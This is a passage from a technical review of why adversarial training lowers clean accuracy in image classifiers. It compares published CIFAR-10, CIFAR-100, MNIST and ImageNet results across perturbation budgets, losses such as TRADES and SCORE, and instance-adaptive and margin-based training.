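$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image of class } i}{r}$$

and predicts the class with the smallest value. For a clean image, the value is 0 for the right class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of size r or less changes each distance by at most r, and therefore each value by at most 1, so no wrong class can overtake the right one. On CIFAR-10, for example, a cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from any dog. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is still within 0.031 of a cat and at least 0.181 from any dog. The argument works because the values change slowly around the data, a property known as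 local Lipschitz continuity.

However, this classifier needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, and a training set is only a sample of those images. With the training images alone, the classifier just copies the label of the nearest one, which works badly for photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images, and that it remains an open question how to train such a network.

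Separation is also a weak property, because two images are at least 0.2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if any single colour value differs by 0.2, and nearly any two photographs differ by that much somewhere. If someone shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, images with different labels would probably still lie more than 2ε apart, except for near-duplicates. The same construction would then give a perfectly robust classifier for the shuffled labels, even though nobody could predict such labels on new images.

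Adversarial training can also fail to find a robust classifier that exists. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for data in which the first coordinate determines the class and the rest are noise. They train a linear classifier on fewer examples than there are coordinates, against an adversary that pushes the first coordinate towards the class boundary. This shrinks the signal during training, while the noise, which happens to separate the few training examples, keeps its full size. The classifier therefore gives more weight to the noise, and both its clean error and its robust error rise with the perturbation budget used in training. The proof covers linear models and perturbations aimed at the signal, not ℓ∞ attacks on deep networks.

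For deep networks, Yang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of accuracy to poor generalisation from training images to new ones. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had 100% accuracy on clean training images and 93.81% on clean test images. After PGD training, the figures were 99.84% and 83.51%. When the images were attacked with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the training images correctly (calculated) but only 43.51% of the test images.

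If this is right, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy, as the finite-sample account in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also implies. Better protection against overfitting should help too. Larger networks should help less, at least where existing networks already fit their training data.

Yang and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to test the point about overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under ten PGD steps from 54.37% to 62.41%. The standard network also improved, from 95.85% to 96.66%, but the clean-accuracy gap still shrank from 4.00 to 2.56 points (calculated). On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of the same TRADES method by only 0.88 points and its robust accuracy by 2.38 points.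 With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.44 points. Overfitting is therefore part of the problem, but most of the CIFAR-10 gap remained with dropout.

### Mislabelled and atypical images

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, also think that accurate and robust classifiers exist for real images, but they look for the cause in particular training examples. CIFAR-10 and MNIST both contain some mislabelled images. Standard training fits these with little harm to clean accuracy, because the network has to give the wrong answer only in a small region around each one. But an adversary can push a neighbouring image into that region. Adversarial training requires the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each training image. Around a mislabelled image, this conflicts with the correctly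 labelled images nearby, so the network tends not to fit the mislabelled one.

Leaving mislabelled images unfitted helps robustness, but training can't distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled rare one, such as an unusual kind of cat. An adversarially trained network may therefore fit neither. A standard network memorises the rare cat and then recognises a similar one in the test set, while the robust network gets both cats wrong. Sanyal and colleagues found such pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They also showed that the CIFAR-10 training images that only the robust network misclassified were more atypical than average, meaning that a network was less likely to classify them correctly if it hadn't trained on them.

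In a more controlled test, they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised group. Adversarial training reduced memorisation but did not prevent most of it, since the network still fitted nearly nine in ten of the random labels (calculated from 15% of 60,000 training images, or 9,000).

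Sanyal and colleagues also report clean accuracy, but not robust accuracy, for three ResNet-50s, one standard and two trained against ℓ2 adversaries.

| Training budget ε (ℓ2) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Clean training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.25 | 99.98 |
| 0.25 | 92.77 | 97.23 |
| 1.0 | 81.62 | 86.03 |

Training accuracy falls about as much as test accuracy. At ε = 0.25, training accuracy drops by 2.75 points and test accuracy by 2.48, and at ε = 1.0 the drops are 13.95 and 13.63 points (calculated). The result at ε = 0.25 fits the memorisation account well, since a few per cent of the training images could plausibly be mislabelled or atypical. At ε = 1.0, however, the network gets one training image in seven wrong, and it is hard to believe that so many are mislabelled or atypical. Training and test accuracy would also fall together if the network were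 too small for the more complicated boundary that robustness requires.

The network of Yang and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with this account. It classified 99.84% of its clean training images correctly but still lost about ten points on the test set, and failure to memorise the few remaining images can't explain much of that loss.

If the memorisation account is right, adding images of rare kinds should help more than adding common ones, because the rare kinds would then stop being rare. A larger network should help only if it learns features that separate rare examples from mislabelled ones.

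### A different definition of robust error

For Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, the problem lies in what adversarial training tries to minimise. Some images are ambiguous, so the correct output is a set of probabilities rather than a single class. Write p(y|x) for the true label probabilities of an image x, and q(y|x) for the model's. The usual robust error is

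$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|x),\; q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where x′ ranges over all images within the budget. It compares the model's output at the perturbed image with the true probabilities at the original one. Suppose that x is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurrier image x′ within the budget is a cat with probability 0.7. The usual error penalises the model for answering 0.7 at x′, although that is correct. When x′ is itself the starting image, the error penalises the model for answering 0.9 at x. The best compromise is flatter than the truth, so even a model that outputs the exact probabilities would not minimise the error.

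Pang and colleagues change one symbol, so that the comparison uses the true probabilities at the perturbed image:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|x'),\; q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

This is the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. The true probabilities now give an error of zero. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a small network trained to minimize SCORE came close to the true curve, while one trained to minimize the usual error did not.

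For real images, nobody knows how the true probabilities change from one image to the next, so researchers can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this with a bound. If a true distance measure D replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the triangle inequality gives

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error therefore also pushes down the upper limit on SCORE. But once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, and the model becomes too smooth. In practice, plain distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared error, for which they prove a similar bound.

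They tested the change with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging five runs under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row for each method shows the results when the loss is also clipped.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | KL divergence | 82.46 | 48.39 |
| PGD training | Squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 |
| PGD training | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 | 49.63 |
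| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 | 49.57 |

With the clipped squared error, TRADES improves on both measures, gaining 2.28 points of clean accuracy and 0.43 points of robust accuracy. PGD training gains mainly robustness. The two losses used different learning rates, each chosen to suit the loss, so the loss is not quite the only difference in the comparison.

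A WRN-28-10 trained with the new loss and a million generated images reached 88.10% clean and 61.51% AutoAttack accuracy at β = 4, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for an earlier model. Some of this gain comes from the choice of β. In separate runs with the squared error, lowering β from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89% and barely changed robust accuracy. The new model's clean accuracy is still 6.68 points below that of RobustBench's standard WRN-28-10 (calculated).

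SCORE lets the probabilities vary within the budget, but Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same. They therefore measure robust accuracy in the usual way, so these gains don't come from an easier test. They argue that the usual training loss would distort the model's probabilities even with unlimited data and a very large network. With SCORE, the conflict between accuracy and robustness should fade as the data grow, provided the network is large enough to represent the true probabilities. They expect some loss of accuracy to remain when data are limited.

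### What experiments can decide

The deepest disagreement is about whether a perturbation within the allowed budget can change an input's most likely class. It can in the data Tsipras and colleagues use, but Pang and colleagues assume it can't. Image datasets can't settle this, because they usually give one label per image and no class probabilities for nearby images. People still recognise perturbed images, which suggests a robust classifier is possible. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore doesn't prove that a robust classifier could reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

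Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate how much loss is unavoidable. If labels are uncertain, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and they argue that requiring one answer throughout a neighbourhood increases this minimum. For CIFAR-10, they put the ceiling on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every attack, at 67.49%. The best method had reached 62.84% by 2023. The ceiling doesn't depend on the type of classifier, yet the WRN-94-16 at the top of RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attack at 8/255, a perturbation limit at least as large as those common in certified training. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, but it would have to do so by more than six points here for the ceiling to hold.

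Results with more data are evidence against a large unavoidable loss on CIFAR-10. The 2023 WRN-28-10 trained with generated images reached 92.44% clean accuracy, within four points of standard networks, and 67.31% AutoAttack accuracy. A smaller unavoidable loss remains possible. Under the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, these two accuracies are compatible with any p above about 0.90 (calculated). Only a network with high robustness and no loss of clean accuracy would refute the idea that some loss is unavoidable on a given dataset. Even if a gap persisted with ever more data, it could still come from the training method.

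More data should also help under the other three accounts, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. Experiments that hold the data fixed are more informative. One could remove the images that adversarial training fails to fit, train a standard network on the rest, and measure how much of the drop in accuracy reappears. If a large share did, that would support Sanyal and colleagues' account. The natural test of Pang and colleagues' account is to change the training loss. Switching to squared error recovered at most 2.28 points on a ResNet-18, where the gap is usually above ten points. But squared error is only a stand-in for SCORE, so this small gain doesn't show that the definition of robust error matters little.

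## How the drop grows with the perturbation budget

All four explanations imply that clean accuracy falls further as the adversary gets stronger, but none predicts how much further. To measure this, researchers have to train the same network several times, changing only the training budget. Hou and Liu did this with five budgets to get a baseline for a network that takes the budget as an input. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, both in per cent.

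| Dataset and network | ε = 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.09 / 0.00 | 93.09 / 20.50 | 91.11 / 28.68 | 88.51 / 36.57 | 84.07 / 43.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 95.37 / 0.00 | 94.67 / 14.12 | 93.22 / 28.29 | 90.91 / 39.79 | 86.40 / 45.09 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42 / 0.01 | 69.83 / 5.05 | 66.11 / 10.76 | 61.08 / 15.93 | 55.62 / 20.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 78.38 / 0.00 | 74.54 / 4.41 | 71.43 / 10.85 | 67.18 / 18.32 | 60.24 / 22.95 |
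| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40 / 0.00 | 60.23 / 7.23 | 58.17 / 21.45 | 55.44 / 33.46 | 51.50 / 36.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 69.84 / 0.01 | 69.08 / 3.47 | 67.50 / 15.27 | 64.43 / 33.59 | 59.82 / 39.61 |

### The loss per unit of budget

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the budget in all six rows. The next table gives the calculated loss in clean accuracy, in points per additional 1/255 of budget.

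| Dataset and network | 0 to 1/255 | 1 to 2/255 | 2 to 4/255 | 4 to 8/255 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5.59 | 3.72 | 2.52 | 1.37 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 3.84 | 3.11 | 2.13 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
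| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 0.76 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls almost linearly as the perturbation budget grows. A constant drop of 1.12 points per 1/255 of budget predicts the model's clean accuracy at every budget to within half a point.

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls fastest at small budgets, so even a little robustness means a substantial loss of accuracy. ResNet-18 loses 5.59 points when trained against an adversary that can change each colour value by only one level out of 255. It loses 9.31 points at 2/255 and 19.80 at 8/255.

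Differences of a point or so between neighbouring cells may be noise. Hou and Liu give only one figure per setting, and clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points across Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs. Noise could easily explain why the first step for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet is very small (0.17 points) and the next is large (2.06). The robust accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet are also surprisingly high. At 8/255, WRN-28-10 keeps about two thirds of its clean accuracy under attack on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about half on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100 (calculated). Hou and Liu report AutoAttack results only for CIFAR-10, so it's hard to tell whether the Tiny-ImageNet attack was as strong as it should have been.

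### What each increase buys

The AutoAttack results for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 show how much robustness the network gets for the accuracy it gives up.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack at 1/255 (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) | At 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.37 | 25.18 | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 94.67 | 85.66 | 73.62 | 44.23 | 7.42 |
| 2/255 | 93.22 | 85.56 | 77.53 | 57.17 | 19.96 |
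| 4/255 | 90.91 | 84.95 | 79.14 | 63.09 | 31.49 |
| 8/255 | 86.40 | 80.94 | 75.03 | 60.88 | 37.51 |

As the training budget grows, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy against an attack at 8/255. The gain is 10.6 points when the budget rises from 0 to 1/255, 5.0 from 2/255 to 4/255, and 1.3 from 4/255 to 8/255 (calculated). If the real attacker can't exceed 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is worse than the one trained at 4/255 in both clean and robust accuracy.

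These exchange rates are rough because the networks trained for 200 epochs (passes over the training data), and long adversarial training often damages robustness. In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.43% at 30 epochs and 31.71% at 200. They attribute the decline to training perturbations that become too weak for the network, while most researchers call it overfitting.

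Whatever the cause, Gowal and colleagues avoided most of the damage by keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. At 8/255, their WRN-28-10 had 13 points more robust accuracy than Hou and Liu's network, under an attack at least comparable to AutoAttack, but about 1.5 points less clean accuracy. Early stopping would therefore make the last step from 4/255 to 8/255 look like a better trade-off, but it might also widen the clean-accuracy gap by a point or two.

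### A smaller network, another norm and an easier dataset

Tsipras and colleagues ran similar sweeps on CIFAR-10 and MNIST in both norms. They used a ResNet much narrower than ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a simple convolutional network for MNIST. Robust accuracy in this table is measured with PGD at each row's training budget, so it isn't comparable across rows.

| Dataset and norm | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points, calculated) |
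|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 92.20 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | −2.56 |
| | 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | −5.66 |
| | 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | −12.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 (0.08) | 91.77 | 84.70 | −0.43 |
| | 80/255 (0.31) | 88.38 | 68.69 | −3.82 |
| | 320/255 (1.25) | 75.75 | 39.76 | −16.45 |
| MNIST | 0 | 99.31 | – | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.36 | 95.05 | +0.05 |
| | 0.2 | 98.99 | 92.86 | −0.32 |
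| | 0.3 | 97.37 | 89.92 | −1.94 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.41 | 97.70 | +0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 99.24 | 88.59 | −0.07 |
| | 2.5 | 97.79 | 63.73 | −1.52 |

The small ResNet loses accuracy faster as the ℓ∞ budget grows. It loses 1.28 points per 1/255 up to 2/255, 1.55 between 2/255 and 4/255, and 1.74 between 4/255 and 8/255 (calculated). On the same dataset, ResNet-18's loss per 1/255 shrank as the budget grew. Network size is one likely reason for the difference, though the training recipes also differ. With the ℓ2 norm, the first small budget reduces accuracy only slightly, and each additional 0.1 of perturbation length then reduces it by roughly 1.3 to 1.4 points (calculated).

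On MNIST, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does not measurably reduce clean accuracy, although this budget is more than three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The drop in accuracy only becomes noticeable at 0.3.

The drop is much larger on ImageNet. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets. At a budget of 3, clean accuracy fell from 73.66% to 56.78% for one architecture, from 65.26% to 50.05% for another and from 60.97% to 41.03% for a third, losses of 16.88, 15.21 and 19.94 points (calculated). The comparison doesn't include robust accuracies.

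A perturbation budget of 3 on ImageNet is similar in average strength to the usual 0.5 on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images have far more pixels. Spread evenly over the image, either perturbation changes each colour value by about 2/255, taking ImageNet images as 224 × 224. Interpolation between the rows above gives a drop of about 6 points for the small ResNet of Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. These figures are all calculated. At similar average strength, clean accuracy therefore falls two or three times as much on ImageNet.

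### Why a larger budget costs more

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the classifier is right when y·w·x is positive. An ℓ∞ adversary does most damage by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which leaves

$$y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \;=\; \sum_i \big(w_i\, y x_i - \varepsilon |w_i|\big)$$

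where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. On average, pixel i helps only if its correlation with the label, |E[y·x_i]|, is larger than ε. Take a pixel with a correlation of 0.15. Without an adversary it adds 0.15 for each unit of weight. At ε = 0.1 it still adds 0.05, but at ε = 0.2 it subtracts 0.05, and the classifier is better off ignoring it. Tsipras and colleagues give this as a rough rule.

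They tested it by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on weakly correlated pixels and had 92.10% clean test accuracy, but only 14.95% under attack at ε = 0.2. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a threshold. On the training images, it had 94.05% clean accuracy and 76.05% under attack, compared with 98.38% clean accuracy for the standard classifier. (Its reported test figures can't both be right. Accuracy under attack, at 74.65%, is higher than clean accuracy, at 70.05%, although the adversary is free to leave an image alone.)

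Tsipras and colleagues also found that ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

If deep networks behave similarly, each increase in the budget removes the next-weakest group of features, and the drop in accuracy depends on how much those features contributed. This would explain why the curves have such different shapes. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so a small budget removes few useful features. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, and telling them apart may depend on weak cues that even a budget of 1/255 destroys. This is only a plausible reading of the curves, since none of these sweeps measured which features deep networks lose.

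Salman and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on twelve other datasets to find the pretraining budget that gave the best clean accuracy on each. The best ℓ2 budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets.

Salman and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to image detail. They enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR images to ImageNet size to fit the networks. Enlarging an image turns each pixel into a block of pixels and increases the distance between classes, an advantage that datasets with finer detail don't have. When they shrank every dataset to 32 × 32 and enlarged it again, accuracy on the others changed with the budget almost exactly as it did on CIFAR. They don't consider this conclusive, but it suggests that a robust network loses fine detail first.

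A larger budget also makes the training images harder to fit, because the network must give the same answer across a larger region around each image, and that region extends closer to the class boundaries. This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that the training accuracy of their ResNet-50s fell as the budget rose.

At the usual budget of 8/255, the perturbation regions around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes don't overlap. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distance between classes imply that these regions first touch at about 27/255. A network could therefore, in principle, fit its training images at 8/255, though doing so is difficult.

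### Budgets that can change the true class

At 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the regions around training images of different classes still do not overlap. Extending WRN-28-10's linear trend to this budget gives a clean accuracy of about 77% (calculated). The actual accuracy is probably lower, because the small ResNet and both MNIST series lose accuracy faster at larger budgets.

By about 32/255, the regions around the closest pairs overlap. Tsipras and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 networks at roughly this budget, four times the usual one, to see what the perturbed images would look like. Many looked like real images of another class, whereas attacks on standard networks produced what looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that perturbations this large can change an image's true class, and that training against them would be impossible.

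The claim is too strong for at least one of the budgets they list. Their large ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, but they had trained a network at that budget that reached 97.37% clean and 89.92% robust accuracy. The claim is more believable for CIFAR-10.

Once a perturbation can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a network counts as robust only if it still answers "cat", which is now wrong. Training at such a budget penalises correct answers, so some of the lost clean accuracy comes from choosing too large a budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have more than 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

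### Training at a different radius from the test

The budget used in training doesn't have to match the one used in testing. Hou and Liu say that a network nearly always does best against attacks at its own training budget, but their AutoAttack results include exceptions. Against attacks at 2/255, the WRN-28-10 trained at 4/255 has 79.14% robust accuracy, while the one trained at 2/255 has 77.53%. Training at the larger budget raises robust accuracy by 1.61 points here and lowers clean accuracy by 2.31 points.

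Gowal and colleagues tried smaller increases, training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8, 8.8 and 9.6/255. They tested every model at 8/255 with a combination of AutoAttack's two main PGD attacks and another attack that targets each wrong class in turn. They used both PGD training and TRADES, each with and without 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

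| Method and training radius | CIFAR-10 only (%) | With extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| PGD training, 8.8/255 | 82.13 / 51.65 | 90.16 / 58.72 |
| PGD training, 9.6/255 | 83.60 / 51.81 | 89.39 / 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93 / 52.80 | 86.86 / 59.21 |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85 / 52.50 | 85.79 / 58.64 |

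With PGD training, a larger radius slightly raises robust accuracy and slightly lowers clean accuracy. With the extra images, going from 8/255 to 9.6/255 lowers clean accuracy by 1.54 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.36 points (calculated). With TRADES and the extra images, a larger radius lowers both. Without them, TRADES does slightly better on both measures at 8.8/255 than at 8/255, but the difference in clean accuracy is well within the noise.

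### Changing the radius or changing the loss

If changing the perturbation radius and changing the TRADES weight β give the same trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, it hardly matters which one a researcher adjusts. Hou and Liu cite Gowal and colleagues as showing that plain adversarial training can match the trade-offs of newer losses if the radius is adjusted.

The table supports this on the original data. PGD training at 9.6/255 has 0.86 points more clean accuracy than TRADES at 8/255 and 0.10 points less robust accuracy, so the two are practically tied. With the extra images, TRADES has a small advantage. Extrapolating PGD training's trade-off at the same rate to TRADES's clean accuracy of 88.36% gives about 59.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.45% for TRADES. The gap is less than half a point, and repeated runs of PGD training varied by ±0.25 points. However, Gowal and colleagues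 didn't vary β, so they compared only short stretches of the two curves.

The TRADES β sweep by Zhang and colleagues covers a wider range and can be compared with other ResNet-18 results. Interpolating linearly between its results for β = 1 and β = 3 gives about 47.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 85.35% clean accuracy. Pan and Yao's plain PGD training had the same clean accuracy and roughly the robust accuracy expected of TRADES, about a point above 47.3% under ten PGD steps and about a point below it under fifty.

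At the other end, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 has 91.11% clean and 28.68% robust accuracy, close to the 91.31% and 26.53% of TRADES at β = 0.1. At intermediate training budgets, their networks have lower robust accuracy than TRADES networks with similar clean accuracy. Training at 4/255 gives 88.51% clean and 36.57% robust accuracy, while TRADES at β = 0.4 gives 87.91% and 41.50%. The long training probably explains some of this difference.

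Hou and Liu's results probably overstate the advantage of changing the radius over lowering the TRADES weight. Their low-weight TRADES model had only 3.31% robust accuracy, with about the same clean accuracy as their network trained at 2/255. But Zhang and colleagues got 26.53% with an even lower weight and almost the same clean accuracy, so the low robust accuracy probably comes from how Hou and Liu trained the model, not from the loss.

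## Adjusting the budget to the example or the threat level

Each network in those sweeps trained with a single budget for all its images, although a budget that suits a clear picture may be too large for an ambiguous one. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give the example of a CIFAR-10 bird that a perturbation of 8/255 can turn into something like a deer. A network trained to label every image in that range "bird" will misclassify similar deer in the test set. A clear picture of a deer can still look like a deer after a much larger perturbation. They therefore give ambiguous images smaller budgets and clear images larger ones.

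Yang and colleagues found that the regions around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes don't overlap at 8/255. That doesn't refute the bird example, because the deer are not in the training set, but the claim is hard to check because nobody can measure the distance to an unseen deer. These methods therefore mostly rely on how easily an attack fools the network being trained. An image that is easy to attack may be ambiguous, or the network may not have learned it well yet.

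### A separate budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues store a budget for every training image and revise it once per epoch. Suppose an image has a budget of 8/255. They first attack it with PGD at 9.9/255, and if the network still classifies it correctly, the target budget is 9.9/255. Otherwise they attack again at 8/255, and the target is 8/255 if this attack fails or 6.1/255 if it succeeds. The stored budget then moves a tenth of the way to the target, which makes it 8.19/255, 8/255 or 7.81/255. The network trains on the image attacked at this new budget, or on the unaltered image if it misclassifies that one. Every image stays at 8/255 for the first 5 or 10 epochs, because attacks succeed against an untrained network and the budgets would shrink rapidly. The average budget settles at around 11/255, above the usual 8/255.

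Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | PGD training | Instance-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.21 / 0.00 | 83.20 / 42.36 | 87.26 / 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 95.50 / 0.00 | 86.85 / 44.84 | 91.34 / 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.88 / 0.01 | 55.11 / 19.91 | 63.90 / 17.11 |
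| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 79.91 / 0.00 | 59.58 / 25.49 | 68.80 / 24.36 |

For the WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap falls from 8.65 to 4.16 points (calculated) and robust accuracy rises. Two other tables by Balaji and colleagues list 90.67% clean accuracy for this network with the same robust accuracy, which would make the gap 4.83 points.

They also trained networks at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and their method gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than the resulting trade-off curve. TRADES is a stronger baseline. Interpolating in the β sweep by Zhang and colleagues gives about 43.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18 with 87.26% clean accuracy. The instance-adaptive ResNet-18 has 43.08% under ten steps with five restarts, and 41.16% under 100 or 1,000 steps. The two sets of results come from different laboratories, but they suggest that lowering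 β achieves about as much as storing a budget for every image.

On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used a training budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. They tested with 1,000-step PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any wrong class. A ResNet-50 had 75.80% clean accuracy after standard training, 50.99% after fixed-budget training and 62.71% after instance-adaptive training. Compared with fixed-budget training, instance-adaptive training raised robust accuracy from 49.11% to 54.63% at 8/255 but lowered it from 35.82% to 22.72% at 16/255. One would also expect this pattern from a smaller fixed budget. Without a network trained at such a budget for comparison, the result could be just a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not a better one.

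### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work directly with an image's margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta$$

For each correctly classified image, PGD finds a perturbation, and a bisection search along its direction locates the point where the prediction changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. An image stops contributing an adversarial loss once its margin, the distance to the boundary, exceeds a limit d_max. Misclassified images contribute only an ordinary loss.

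Ding and colleagues prove that training at a fixed budget larger than an example's margin need not increase that margin. Such training lowers the loss at a point already beyond the decision boundary, but the boundary may stay where it is or move closer to the example. They checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images in the ℓ2 norm. After PGD training at a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

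For the ℓ∞ norm, they tested each CIFAR-10 network with 320 PGD attacks, some computed on the network itself and the rest on other networks. An image counts as robust only if all 320 attacks fail.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
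| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

With d_max at 20/255, MMA has 1.42 points more clean accuracy than PGD training at 8/255 and 0.42 points more robust accuracy at that budget (calculated). TRADES has 1.64 points less clean accuracy than this MMA network and 6.03 points more robust accuracy. MMA's clearest advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen limit. PGD training at 24/255 failed, with 10.90% clean accuracy and 10.34% robust accuracy at 8/255, while MMA still produced a useful network with d_max at 32/255.

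### Stopping the attack early or limiting the margin

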